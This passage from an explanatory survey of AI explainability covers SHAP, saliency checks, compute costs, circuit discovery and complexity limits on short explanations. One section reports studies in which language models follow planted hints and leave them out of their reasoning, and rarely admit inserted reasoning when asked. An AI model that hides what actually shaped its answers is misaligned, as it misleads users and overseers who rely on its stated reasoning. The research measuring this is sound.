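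Models that make the same decisions can also get different charts. Sengupta and colleagues note that SHAP can redistribute importance when two features carry the same information. Suppose a model approves anyone with a steady income and low debt. For an applicant who has both, SHAP gives each factor 1/2 of the importance. The lender then records income twice, from payslips and from bank statements, and the two records always agree. Income's total share rises to 2/3 if the model requires both records, but falls to 1/3 if either is enough. These two models would decide differently only if the records disagreed, which never happens with real applicants, but SHAP's calculation creates such cases by switching on one feature at a time.

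### Convincing explanations and hidden influences

An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of a photo that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. In an early demonstration in 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's trained parameters with random numbers and found that some saliency methods still produced very similar maps. Those maps could look convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which are visible in the photo whatever the classifier has learned.

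Researchers often test whether a language model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, describe a model's answers to a question about which ancient culture was once called the temple-mound builders. Without a hint, the model correctly chose the Mississippian culture. When the prompt added that a Stanford professor thought the answer was the Hohokam culture, the model switched to that answer. One response gave respect for the professor's choice as the reason. Another claimed only that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds, which sounds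 like a reason but leaves out the hint that changed the answer.

DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, acknowledged the professor in 59% of the cases where it switched, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. Reasoning models from Google and Alibaba reached 68% and 47%. The rates depended heavily on the hint. When a black square marked the suggested answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the square only 25% of the time, and when a user asked "Are you sure?", the rates for all the models were close to zero.

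Chua and Evans also used GPT-4o to grade responses, and it gave higher grades to those that did not mention the hint. This suggests that training a model to score well with a grader could make its reasoning more plausible and less faithful. The evidence is indirect, because they had no access to the graders developers used in training.

Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 models with public parameters. In 10,276 cases, a text hint changed a model's answer to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young checked each case in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for key phrases and passed unclear cases to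 a panel of three language models.

| Model | Developer | Acknowledged the hint, phrase search and panel | Acknowledged the hint, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | AI2 | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | StepFun | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 94.8% | 74.8% |
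| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | Baidu | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | NVIDIA | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | AI2 | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | ByteDance | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Published rates for DeepSeek-R1 therefore run from 39% to 95%. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and the model may have changed between the studies, but the choice of judge affects the rate even when the responses are identical. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young examines 2,034 cases in which a professor's supposed opinion changed the answer. In 883 of them, the phrase search and panel found an acknowledgement and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened only twice. Much of the disagreement was about whether the reasoning only has to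 mention the professor or has to show that the answer depended on him. The choice of judge also affects how models rank, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one check and seventh by the other.

Users who read only the final answer learn much less. Using a cruder keyword search, Young found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. In the medical study by Afolabi and colleagues, the three commercial models followed wrong hints 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint in about half of cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

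Asking a model afterwards may not reveal what influenced its answer either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text into models' reasoning. The insertions reliably changed the answers, but the models rarely disclosed this when asked.

### Leaving out a hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text cannot list everything that affected a large network's answer. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning texts failed. When they replaced the failed texts with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. So some of the texts influenced the answer even though they left out the hint.

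They also generated many responses to each question. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was black squares or an answer hidden in the question's metadata.

The objection shows that a failed hint test does not make the whole text false. But a user normally sees only one response, so it doesn't help her that another attempt might have mentioned the professor. The omission is also serious because the hint decided the answer. Someone who reads that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds will look for the error in the model's knowledge of history, when the professor's opinion caused it.

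The results of hint tests may also not carry over to harder tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task well. A model may be able to choose between four answers without writing anything down, but need to write out the steps of a long calculation. Those steps are then part of how the model reaches its result, and an error in one can change that result. But the paper also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so a long text does not show that the model needed all of it.

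## Computational cost: what it takes to produce and check an explanation

Testing an explanation by deleting features or disabling parts of a network means running the system again, sometimes millions of times. Producing the explanation can take just as many runs. The two steps happen at different times and are often done by different people, so explanations that a lender can produce with little computation may take an auditor a lot of computation to check.

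### Four separate costs

A developer may first have to build the explainer once for each version of the system, for example by training a surrogate model. Each explanation then takes some computing to produce, and more to check. Experts also spend time designing the method, running it and interpreting the results.

A language model's written reasoning takes little computation to produce but a lot to check. The model writes the reasoning along with its answer, so it needs no separate explainer. Checking the reasoning with a hint test requires further runs of the model and a judge to assess the reasoning, and the test covers only one possible influence on the answer. Building a surrogate decision tree requires many runs of the original system, but the developer can then read an explanation off the tree with almost no further computation.

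### Thirty features instead of four

Anyone can check an explanation of the four-condition lending model by going through all 16 types of applicant. Suppose the lender moves to a model with 30 yes/no features that takes 10 milliseconds to assess an applicant. To calculate exact Shapley values by brute force, an analyst needs the model's output for every possible group of features. That requires 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) evaluations, or about 124 days for one decision. Spreading the work over 1,000 computers would cut this to about three hours, but another ten features would multiply the work by 1,024 and bring the time back to about four months.

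Checking a much simpler explanation can also take weeks. Suppose the lender tells an applicant that her steady income and low debt were enough for approval, whatever her other 28 features. Those features have 2²⁸ (about 268 million) possible combinations, so trying them all would take 31 days. The analyst may find a counterexample within seconds if the explanation is false, but she has to try every combination to confirm that it is true.

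She could instead try 300 random combinations, which takes three seconds. If the model approves all 300, she can be 95% confident that it refuses no more than about 1% of combinations, because a model that refused 1% would approve all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). But 1% of 268 million is about 2.7 million, so the lender's "whatever her other features" claim could still be false for millions of combinations. Lowering the limit to one in a million with the same confidence would take about 3 million checks, or a little over eight hours.

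The analyst can also estimate Shapley values by sampling, averaging over randomly chosen orders of the features instead of all of them. One order takes about 30 evaluations and gives one measurement for every feature. Running 1,000 orders takes about five minutes, and if the model's output is 0 or 1, the average for each feature has a standard error of at most about 0.03. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many, or about 20 minutes.

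*COMET* (Chaudhary, Renda et al., 2024) explains neural networks that predict how fast a processor will run a short piece of code. Ideally, an explanation would list a small set of the code's features such that no change to the others could noticeably alter the prediction. Confirming this would require a prediction for every possible variant of the code. *COMET* instead requires a high enough probability that the prediction stays nearly the same, which it estimates from random variants. In one example with three instructions, the explanation was that the second instruction needs the result of the first, so the processor can't run them at the same time. An engineer can use this to judge whether the network relies on the right feature, even without proof that the explanation holds for every variant.

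### Which models are easy to explain

Brute force is the slowest method, and some models allow much faster ones. Computer scientists call a task easy, or tractable, if an algorithm can always do it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. For thousands of the tasks they call hard, nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers believe none exists.

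Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how hard it is to answer several questions about a model's decisions. The four-condition lending model illustrates them:

- What is the smallest change that would alter the decision? An applicant with only a steady income and a guarantor needs one change.
- Are certain features enough to settle the decision? A steady income and low debt are.
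- What is the smallest set of features that settles it? For an applicant who meets all four conditions, the smallest sets have two.
- How many types of applicant with certain features would the model approve? It approves five of the eight types with a steady income.

They considered decision trees, neural networks, and simple points systems that add up weighted features and approve anyone above a cut-off:

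| Task | Decision tree | Points system | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Check whether given features settle the decision | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Find the smallest set that settles it | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Count the approved types | Easy | Hard | Hard |

An analyst can explain a decision about an applicant by giving the smallest set of features that settles it. In a points system, she can find this set by ranking the features by how strongly they support the decision, then taking them from the top until the decision would stand even if all the others counted against it. A decision tree has no such ranking. She can easily check whether a proposed set settles the decision by looking for a branch that fits those features and ends in a different decision, but finding the smallest set may require trying a huge number of combinations.

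"Harder still" means that the task would probably remain hard even with a machine that instantly solved the other hard yes/no problems. Hard tasks also differ in how well they can be approximated. Barceló and colleagues show that an algorithm can quickly get very close to the right count for a points system but, under standard assumptions, not for neural networks.

These results support the common belief that neural networks are harder to explain than simpler models, although Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability. A points system with 10,000 features would be easy for a computer to analyse, but a borrower could not make sense of it. Barceló and colleagues also find that whether trees or points systems are easier to explain depends on the question asked.

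### Shapley values: the cost depends on what "missing" means

The computing time needed for Shapley values depends on the model and on how the analyst fills in missing features. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved that when the features are independent, calculating Shapley values is as hard as calculating the model's average output. An analyst who can quickly calculate that average for any mix of applicants can combine a modest number of such averages to get the Shapley values.

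A decision tree's average prediction is easy to compute because each applicant ends up at exactly one leaf. The analyst multiplies each leaf's prediction by the probability of reaching it and adds up the results. A tree with 1,000 leaves needs only 1,000 multiplications, even if its 30 features allow a billion combinations. Averages are also easy to compute for linear regression and for groups of trees whose outputs are added together. They are hard to compute for many neural networks and, more surprisingly, for logistic regression, one of the simplest and most widely used models. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, so the analyst cannot average each feature separately.

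*When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) finds that other attribution scores besides Shapley values have this link to averages, and that some scores may be easier to calculate than the averages.

Real features are rarely independent, since people with high incomes may have less debt, for example. Suppose the analyst knows an applicant's income but treats her debt as missing. She has three common options:

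- Baseline: use a fixed reference value for the debt.
- Interventional: draw the debt at random from all applicants.
- Conditional: draw it only from applicants with the same income.

The conditional option avoids unrealistic combinations of income and debt, but it can require far more computation. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that when the analyst uses a dataset to represent the population, calculating conditional Shapley values is computationally hard even for a model that simply outputs one of its features. Calculating that model's average output takes only one pass through the same data.

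*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares all three options. With the baseline and interventional options, Shapley values are easy to compute for linear regression, single decision trees and groups of trees that add up their outputs, even when the features depend on each other in fairly complicated ways, but hard for groups of trees that vote on a category. For neural networks, even the baseline option is hard.

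This distinction matters for TreeSHAP, a popular fast algorithm for trees. Van den Broeck and colleagues argue that the conditional problem it was meant to solve is hard, so no correction could make it both exact and always fast. Marzouk and colleagues note that TreeSHAP typically calculates the interventional version, which is easy to compute for many tree models. A user can therefore get an exact answer quickly, but it may be wrong for her purpose if she wanted the conditional version. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP, a general approximation, also works on neural networks but has no formal guarantee of accuracy.

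### Proving that a few features are enough

An analyst can sometimes prove that certain features settle a neural network's decision without trying every combination of the others. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* with a network that has three inputs and chooses between two classes. They fix the second and third inputs, let the first take any value from 0 to 1, and calculate the lowest and highest number that each unit could produce. The score for class 1 stays between 15 and 22, and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55, so class 2 wins for all of the infinitely many values the first input could take.

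A neural network verifier is software that does this kind of calculation for larger networks. The ranges often overlap, and the verifier must then do more work to find out whether the decision can really change. In the worst case, the time it needs grows exponentially.

To find a short explanation, the analyst starts with all the features and tries to remove them one at a time. She leaves a feature out if the verifier proves that the remaining ones still settle the decision, and otherwise puts it back. For an applicant who meets all four lending conditions, she can remove steady income because the other three conditions still guarantee approval. She can then remove low debt because the guarantor and the savings record still guarantee it. She keeps those two because neither is enough alone. This method takes one check per feature, so 30 features take 30 checks. If the analyst had tried the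 features in reverse order, she would have kept steady income and low debt instead.

The resulting explanation is minimal in that no single feature can be removed from it, but it is not always the smallest possible one, which would take far more work to find. Many researchers also let the unlisted features vary only slightly from their actual values. This makes the proof easier but supports a weaker statement. For example, an applicant might learn that small changes to her debt would not matter, but not whether large ones would.

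Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation further by merging units that behave alike to make a smaller network. They track the error this introduces so that any set of features that determines the smaller network's decision also determines the original's. The reverse does not always hold, so explanations from a very small network tend to include unnecessary features. They then enlarge the network in steps, which shrinks the explanation. In their experiments, this produced smaller explanations faster than earlier verifier-based methods. Faster methods without proofs usually chose features that did not determine the decision.

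Some networks have a structure that shortens the search. A neural additive model processes each feature separately and adds up the results, like a points system with curves instead of fixed weights. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the number of verifier calls for such models to roughly the logarithm of the number of features, or about five for 30 features.

### Finding circuits

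A researcher looking for a circuit has the same problem on a larger scale, because a network usually has far more internal parts than inputs. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the task of finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces a network's output by itself. This is hard even for a single input, and harder still if the circuit must work for all inputs. It remains hard in networks with few layers. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size.

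An easier version of the task is to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which works and has at least one part that the researcher knows it needs. She lists the network's parts in some order and removes the first half. If the rest still works, she removes more, and if it fails, she puts some back. She halves the number of parts she moves each time, so she soon reaches a point where removing one more part breaks the circuit. The circuit's other parts may include many that do nothing.

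Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the number of checks needed to find circuits of different quality. In GPT-2 small, which has roughly 32,000 connections, repeated halving would take about 15 checks, or a fraction of a second if each check takes 10 milliseconds. Trying to remove each connection once would take 32,000 checks, or five minutes. To make sure that no single remaining connection can be removed, the researcher may have to go through the list repeatedly, which could take about 500 million checks, or two months.

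Even the two-month search may not find the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a network with two yes/no inputs and six parts, whose output is "yes" if an odd number of the parts produce a "yes". One part copies the second input, two copy the first input, and the contributions of the other three cancel out, so the network's output always equals its second input. The three copying parts form a circuit that gives the same output, and removing any one of them breaks it. But removing both copies of the first input at once leaves a single part that still gives the correct output.

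These counts don't reflect how much computation each check takes. Proving that a circuit matches a network over a continuous range of inputs takes much more computation than running both on a few examples. Hadad and colleagues proved this kind of match for circuits in some standard image classifiers, while the circuits they found by sampling stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the images.

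### When hard problems are manageable

A task counts as hard if some cases take too long, even if most are quick. So a neural network that has learned the lender's four-condition rule might be easy to analyse, even though analysing neural networks is hard in general. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case results may not describe how hard a model is to explain in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues write that hardness "should not paralyze" efforts to interpret networks.

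A researcher can often make a hard task manageable by limiting one part of it. If she suspects ten units and wants to know whether disabling any combination of them would change the network's output for a certain input, she has only 1,024 combinations to check, however large the rest of the network is. Adolfi and colleagues also show that she can translate the search for a small circuit on one input into a standard logic problem. Programmers have spent decades improving software for that problem, and it often works well in practice. She can't use this translation if the circuit has to work for all inputs.

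Training may also tend to produce networks that are easier to analyse than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way, because existing methods for finding circuits often disagree with each other and produce circuits that do not match the network. They suggest that a popular method, which removes parts one at a time when the effect is small, gives interesting results because it is good at finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why its circuits can look right on the tested inputs but contain unnecessary parts or fail on other inputs. A quick method may therefore succeed by solving an easier problem, and researchers who use it should identify that problem.

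### Paying in advance

With fast algorithms for explaining tree-based models, developers do most of the work. Once somebody has written and tested the software, every user can produce explanations with little computation. But a lender benefits only if it uses a suitable model, and replacing a neural network with trees may change how often the system is right.

A lender that keeps its neural network can train a second network to predict the explanations from applicants' features. Suppose it calculates attributions for 5,000 past decisions to use as training examples, sampling 1,000 orders for each. At five minutes per decision, the examples take about 17 days to produce, before training begins. Once trained, the second network might produce an explanation in 10 milliseconds.

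This saves a lender with 100,000 decisions to explain a lot of computing, because sampling each one separately would take almost a year. An auditor who wants to examine 50 decisions wouldn't benefit, because she could sample them all in about four hours. The lender also has to produce new examples whenever it changes its lending model substantially.

Using the trained explainer takes much less computation than checking it. The explainer can be wrong about any particular applicant, and its output doesn't show when it is. The lender could compare 500 of its predictions with newly sampled attributions, which would take about 42 hours. This would give a good estimate of the average error, but the explainer may do much worse on unusual applicants, who are rare in both its training examples and the 500 checked cases.

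Expert time can also reduce computing. Chaudhary and colleagues could not use existing tools to generate variants of a piece of code, because some produce invalid code and others rely on a notion of "nearby" inputs that does not exist for code. They designed their own way of generating valid variants, which let them explain a prediction with a reasonable number of runs. Their method needs no access to the inside of the network, so it can be used on different networks without a redesign. But they built it for one family of processors and expect that adapting it to another would take considerable engineering work.

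## Why a short explanation must leave something out

Computing power alone cannot make a short explanation complete. A lender with no limit on computation could search every short explanation of its model and pick the best one, but that explanation might still be wrong about some applicants. The four-condition lending model is small enough that we can calculate exactly how much a shorter explanation loses.

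### Shortening the lending rule

The model approves anyone with a steady income and low debt, or with a guarantor and a long savings record. Suppose an explanation has to predict the decision for every applicant but may use only some of the four conditions. If all 16 types of applicant count equally, the best rules are:

| Conditions used | Best rule | Types predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuse everyone | 9 |
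| One | Approve anyone with a steady income | 11 |
| Two | Approve anyone with a steady income and low debt | 13 |
| Three | No improvement on the two-condition rule | 13 |
| Four | The full rule | 16 |

The most accurate rule that uses only steady income predicts approval for people who have it and refusal for everyone else. The model approves five of the eight types of people with a steady income and refuses six of the eight types without one, so the rule is right for 11 of the 16 types. The best rule based on any other single condition is equally accurate.

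The accuracy of a two-condition rule depends on which two conditions it uses. The model approves all four types with a steady income and low debt and refuses nine of the other 12, so a rule that approves only those with both is right for 13 of the 16 types. A rule based on steady income and a guarantor can be right for at most 11. The model approves three of the four types with both, half of the eight types with just one, and none of the four types with neither, so the best possible score is 3 + 4 + 4 = 11.

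Adding the guarantor to the better pair gains nothing. The rule already matches the model on the four types with a steady income and low debt, and on the six others without a guarantor, whom the model refuses. The remaining six types have a guarantor but lack a steady income, low debt or both. The model approves the three with a long savings record and refuses the three without, so a rule that ignores savings can match it on only three of the six. The total is again 4 + 6 + 3 = 13. A designer who added one condition at a time until the score stopped improving would stop at two, and her explanation would omit the other way to get a loan.

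The omission looks even smaller if few people qualify that way. Suppose 10,000 people apply, and 60 of them have a guarantor and a long savings record but not both a steady income and low debt. The two-condition rule is then right for 99.4% of applicants but wrong for all 60 of these. Anyone in that position who read the rule beforehand would expect a refusal and might not apply.

### Kolmogorov complexity

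Counting conditions only works for rules like this one, but *Kolmogorov complexity* applies to explanations of any form. The Kolmogorov complexity of a model f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that gives the same output as f for every input.

For a lending model with 30 yes/no features, a table of decisions for all 2³⁰ types of applicant would take about a billion bits, or 134 megabytes. If the model follows the four-condition rule and ignores the other 26 features, a program of a few dozen characters can replace the table. Most possible rules can't be shortened this much. A table of N bits can be filled in 2ᴺ ways, but fewer than 2ᴺ⁻⁹ programs are at least ten bits shorter than the table, so fewer than one rule in 500 can be shortened by even ten bits.

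The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but the difference between any two languages is limited. A fixed translation program can convert any program in one language into the other, so the shortest programs in the two languages differ in length by no more than the length of the translator. Mathematicians call this the invariance theorem. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every model, so researchers use it to prove general limits rather than to measure real systems.

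### Rao's gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler model g that gives an output for every input, as a surrogate model of the whole system does. The paper's *complexity gap theorem* concerns explanations that are simpler than the model by more than a fixed constant c:

If K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

Suppose f and g agreed on every input. Then the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) would be no larger than K(g). This contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

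The theorem follows almost directly from the definition. K(f) is the length of the shortest program with exactly the model's outputs, so any shorter program must give a different output for at least one input. The theorem guarantees only one such disagreement, which could be trivial or could be a hidden fault that makes the system dangerous.

A rule can be much simpler than the model it explains and still have a very small average error. Suppose the 30-feature model follows the four-condition rule except for a million arbitrarily chosen types of applicant, for whom it does the opposite. Listing the exceptions would typically take about 11.5 million bits, so the model is far more complex than the rule. But there are more than a billion types, so the rule is right for 99.9% of them. If the model instead did the opposite of the rule for everyone from one town, one extra clause would describe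 the exceptions. The gap in complexity would be much smaller, but leaving out that clause would hide discrimination.

Rao also derives a minimum size for the error, equal to the smallest possible difference between two outputs. This bound applies to the worst-case error, not the average. For a yes/no decision, it means that the explanation is wrong about at least one person, which already follows from the gap theorem.

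Another of Rao's theorems does concern average error, for a rule chosen at random from all possible rules. The counting argument in its proof shows that an explanation up to about 18% of the full table's length will almost certainly be wrong for at least a quarter of all types. With 30 features, 18% of the table is more than 190 million bits, so the result covers any readable explanation. The theorem as stated extends this to explanations only slightly shorter than the table, which cannot be right, because an explanation that listed three-quarters of the table and guessed the rest would be wrong for only about an eighth of types. However, a lender trains its model to find patterns in past loans, so the model is unlikely to resemble a random rule.

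### The regulatory trilemma

Rao uses the gap theorem to argue that regulators cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error all at once. The argument has four steps:

- People can understand explanations only up to some level of complexity.
- If nobody restricts the capabilities of AI systems, their complexity can exceed that level by any amount.
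- By the gap theorem, every explanation that people can understand will then be wrong for some input.
- As the gap grows, this error stops being negligible.

The last step does not follow. The minimum error in Rao's proof is the smallest difference between two outputs, which stays the same however large the gap becomes. The million exceptions show that a huge gap can leave an average error of 0.1%. So the trilemma holds if regulators reject even one wrong prediction, but they can still ask for an explanation that is right 99.9% of the time.

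Capability and complexity are also only loosely related. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every possible continuation would fit on a few pages, although no computer could finish running it. In practice, more capable systems may well need longer programs because they have to work quickly, but Kolmogorov complexity does not account for running time.

Rao's policy suggestions do not depend on the disputed step. Regulators can limit the complexity of the systems they allow, accept some explanation error, or drop the requirement that people understand the explanations. They can also set a separate standard for each purpose by specifying which inputs an explanation must cover, how much error is acceptable, and what form it should take. An explanation for a borrower might have to cover only applicants like her, while one for an auditor would have to cover all applicants.

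### Performance, explanation length and the complexity of the task

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, relate the length of an explanation to how well the system performs. They argue that four things cannot all be true: the task is complex, the system performs well, people can understand the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. Unlike impossibility results about feature rankings, theirs applies to explanations of any form, and it covers language models, whose answers are partly random.

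Their inequality relates three quantities, all in bits:

- **Predictive performance.** If the model gives answer y to prompt x with probability Q(y|x), its score is −log₂ Q(y|x). Lower is better. The score is 0 if the model is certain to give the answer, 1 if the probability is one half, and about 10 if it is one in a thousand. This is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure for language models.
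- **Explanation length, L.** Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed computer program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible answer to any desired precision. This definition concerns the model's outputs, but one can include its internal workings by treating them as part of the output.
- **Complexity of the answer, C(y|x).** This is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer when given the prompt.

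For any prompt, any answer, and any completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to that prompt, they prove that

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L + 2 log₂(L + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The constant c depends on the programming language and the program that interprets explanations, but not on the model, the prompt or the answer. It is negative in the proof, which weakens the bound.

The proof uses the explanation to compress answers. Suppose Ann wants to send an answer to Ben, who already has the prompt. She sends him the explanation, and his computer uses it to calculate how likely the model was to give each answer. She then sends a codeword that identifies the right one. A standard code gives likely answers short codewords, so this takes only about −log₂ Q(y|x) more bits. The explanation, the codeword and some fixed decoding software together make a program that produces the answer from the prompt,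 and no such program can be shorter than C(y|x). The term 2 log₂(L + 1) accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

Suppose the right answer has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the model gives it a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. The codeword supplies 200 bits, so the explanation and its end marker must supply the other 800. If we ignore the constant, the explanation needs at least 780 bits, or about 110 characters of plain English text.

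The same inequality holds on average over many prompts and their right answers. If the answers are complex and the model gives them high probabilities, the explanations have to be long. Suzuki and Wang then assume that people cannot understand a very long explanation. The parameters of an open model are a completely faithful explanation of it, but even a small model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, is 28 billion bits long. Reading them all at a normal speed, day and night, would take about seven years. Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

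### When a task counts as complex

A complex answer can have a short explanation. Suppose a model has to predict 100 tosses of a fair coin. A typical result takes about 100 bits to describe. Even the best model can assign it a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the codeword accounts for all 100 bits. "It predicts a fair coin" is a complete explanation, and its short length is consistent with the inequality.

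The inequality requires a long explanation only when the model can predict a complex answer. Suzuki and Wang give the example of a task whose only correct answer is a long string with no pattern. A model that always answers correctly must contain the string in some form, and so must any completely faithful explanation of the model.

They measure the complexity of individual answers because the complexity of the whole task would be misleading. They prove that a task can be arbitrarily complex even when a model with a short, completely faithful explanation performs almost perfectly on it. The million exceptions in the lending example similarly add greatly to the complexity of the model but hardly affect how often the short rule is right.

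Nobody can calculate the average complexity of the answers that people want from a language model. Suzuki and Wang point out that text generators performed poorly until very large models appeared, which suggests that no short program can produce such answers. They present this as a hypothesis and not as part of the proof.

### How long the explanation has to be

The inequality can never require the explanation of a single response to be much longer than the response itself, because one program that produces the response contains a copy of it and prints it. C(y|x) therefore cannot exceed the length of the encoded response plus a constant for the printing instructions. A 500-word response has about 2,800 characters, so, apart from the constants, the inequality cannot require an explanation much longer than a page of text, which most people can read.

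The inequality is nearly uninformative for yes/no decisions, because the answer takes one bit and so its complexity is at most one bit plus a constant. If the model always gives the same decision for the same application, a sentence such as "the model refuses this applicant" is completely faithful under Suzuki and Wang's definition. It specifies the probability of each answer exactly, but it does not help the applicant understand why she was refused.

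A global explanation has to cover every prompt, so applying the compression argument to many prompts at once gives a stronger limit. Suppose a model correctly answers a million yes/no questions about unrelated facts, with near certainty, and the answers follow no pattern. Anyone could reconstruct all million answers from a completely faithful global explanation. The explanation must therefore contain about a million bits, or some 140,000 characters, up to an additive constant. Language models have learned many facts of this kind, so a short global explanation cannot determine everything they do.

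Suzuki and Wang acknowledge two limits of their result. It covers only complete faithfulness, so it does not rule out a short explanation that gets every probability right to within one percentage point. It also leaves out running time, which can make the bound too lenient. For example, the prime factors of a 600-digit number have low complexity given the number, because a short program can find them by trying every possible divisor. That program would not finish in anyone's lifetime, so a model that gave the factors quickly would have to work differently, and a useful explanation of it might have to be longer than the bound requires.

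### Short and exact explanations of single decisions

People often want to understand one decision, and an explanation of one decision can be both short and exact. A steady income and low debt are enough for approval, and so are a guarantor and a long savings record. Every refusal can be explained by two missing conditions, one from each pair. For example, the model refuses anyone who has neither a steady income nor a guarantor, whatever else is in the application. All 16 types of applicant can therefore have an exact explanation with two conditions, although no single two-condition rule matches the model for more than 13 of them.

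The gap theorem does not apply to these explanations because they don't predict decisions for other people. They are sound but incomplete. A global explanation can also be sound but incomplete if it is allowed to make no prediction in some cases.

However, some models have no short local explanations. Suppose a lender approved anyone who met an odd number of the four conditions. Changing any condition would reverse the decision, so an exact explanation of any decision would have to mention all four. A rule that used only three would be right for 8 of the 16 types, no better than guessing. The full rule takes only a few words, so a model can have a short global explanation without having shorter local ones.

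Rao argues that local explanations are also much shorter for models with numerical inputs and outputs, provided that small changes to the input have limited effects. Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 12%, and its estimates for all applications within a certain distance of hers differ from that by at most five percentage points. "About 12%" is then a short explanation that is accurate to within five points for all of them, but it doesn't show what the risk depends on.

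For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the area into small regions, each with its own estimate, and claims that a short program can look up the right one. Rao does not count the space needed to store the estimates. With 30 features and ten regions along each, there are 10³⁰ regions. The program can avoid storing every estimate only if the estimates follow a simple pattern, so the claim does not hold for every model.

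Rao also shows that an explanation can be shorter if it only has to cover inputs that actually occur. Income, rent and spending tend to rise together, for instance, so most combinations of the three never appear in a loan application. If data with 1,000 features varies in only about ten independent ways, the explanation length needed for a given precision depends on the ten, not the 1,000. The shorter explanation may fail if the lender starts to receive unusual applications.

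### Shared vocabulary and human difficulty

An explanation can be shorter if the reader already knows the terms. A loan officer who has learned that "profile P" means a steady income and low debt can read "approved under profile P" hundreds of times a year. New terms slowed readers down in the alien experiments, so learning one may be worth the effort for the loan officer but not for an applicant who will read only one letter.

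Shared vocabulary does not avoid the gap theorem, because the theorem applies to the definitions and the explanation together. But it affects what the theorems mean for people. The invariance theorem allows description lengths in two languages to differ by up to the length of a translator between them. That difference hardly matters for a program of a billion bits, but it can be much longer than a paragraph of explanation. In Suzuki and Wang's inequality, the constant becomes more negative as the program that interprets explanations gets longer. If that program stands for what the reader already knows, the inequality places a weaker requirement on an explanation for an expert.

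Rao also assumes that Kolmogorov complexity corresponds to the mental effort needed to understand a model. The paper gives no experimental evidence for this and leaves measures that better reflect human thinking to future research. The perfect chess program is a clear counterexample, because it is short and a programmer could follow every line, but she could not use it to predict the next move.

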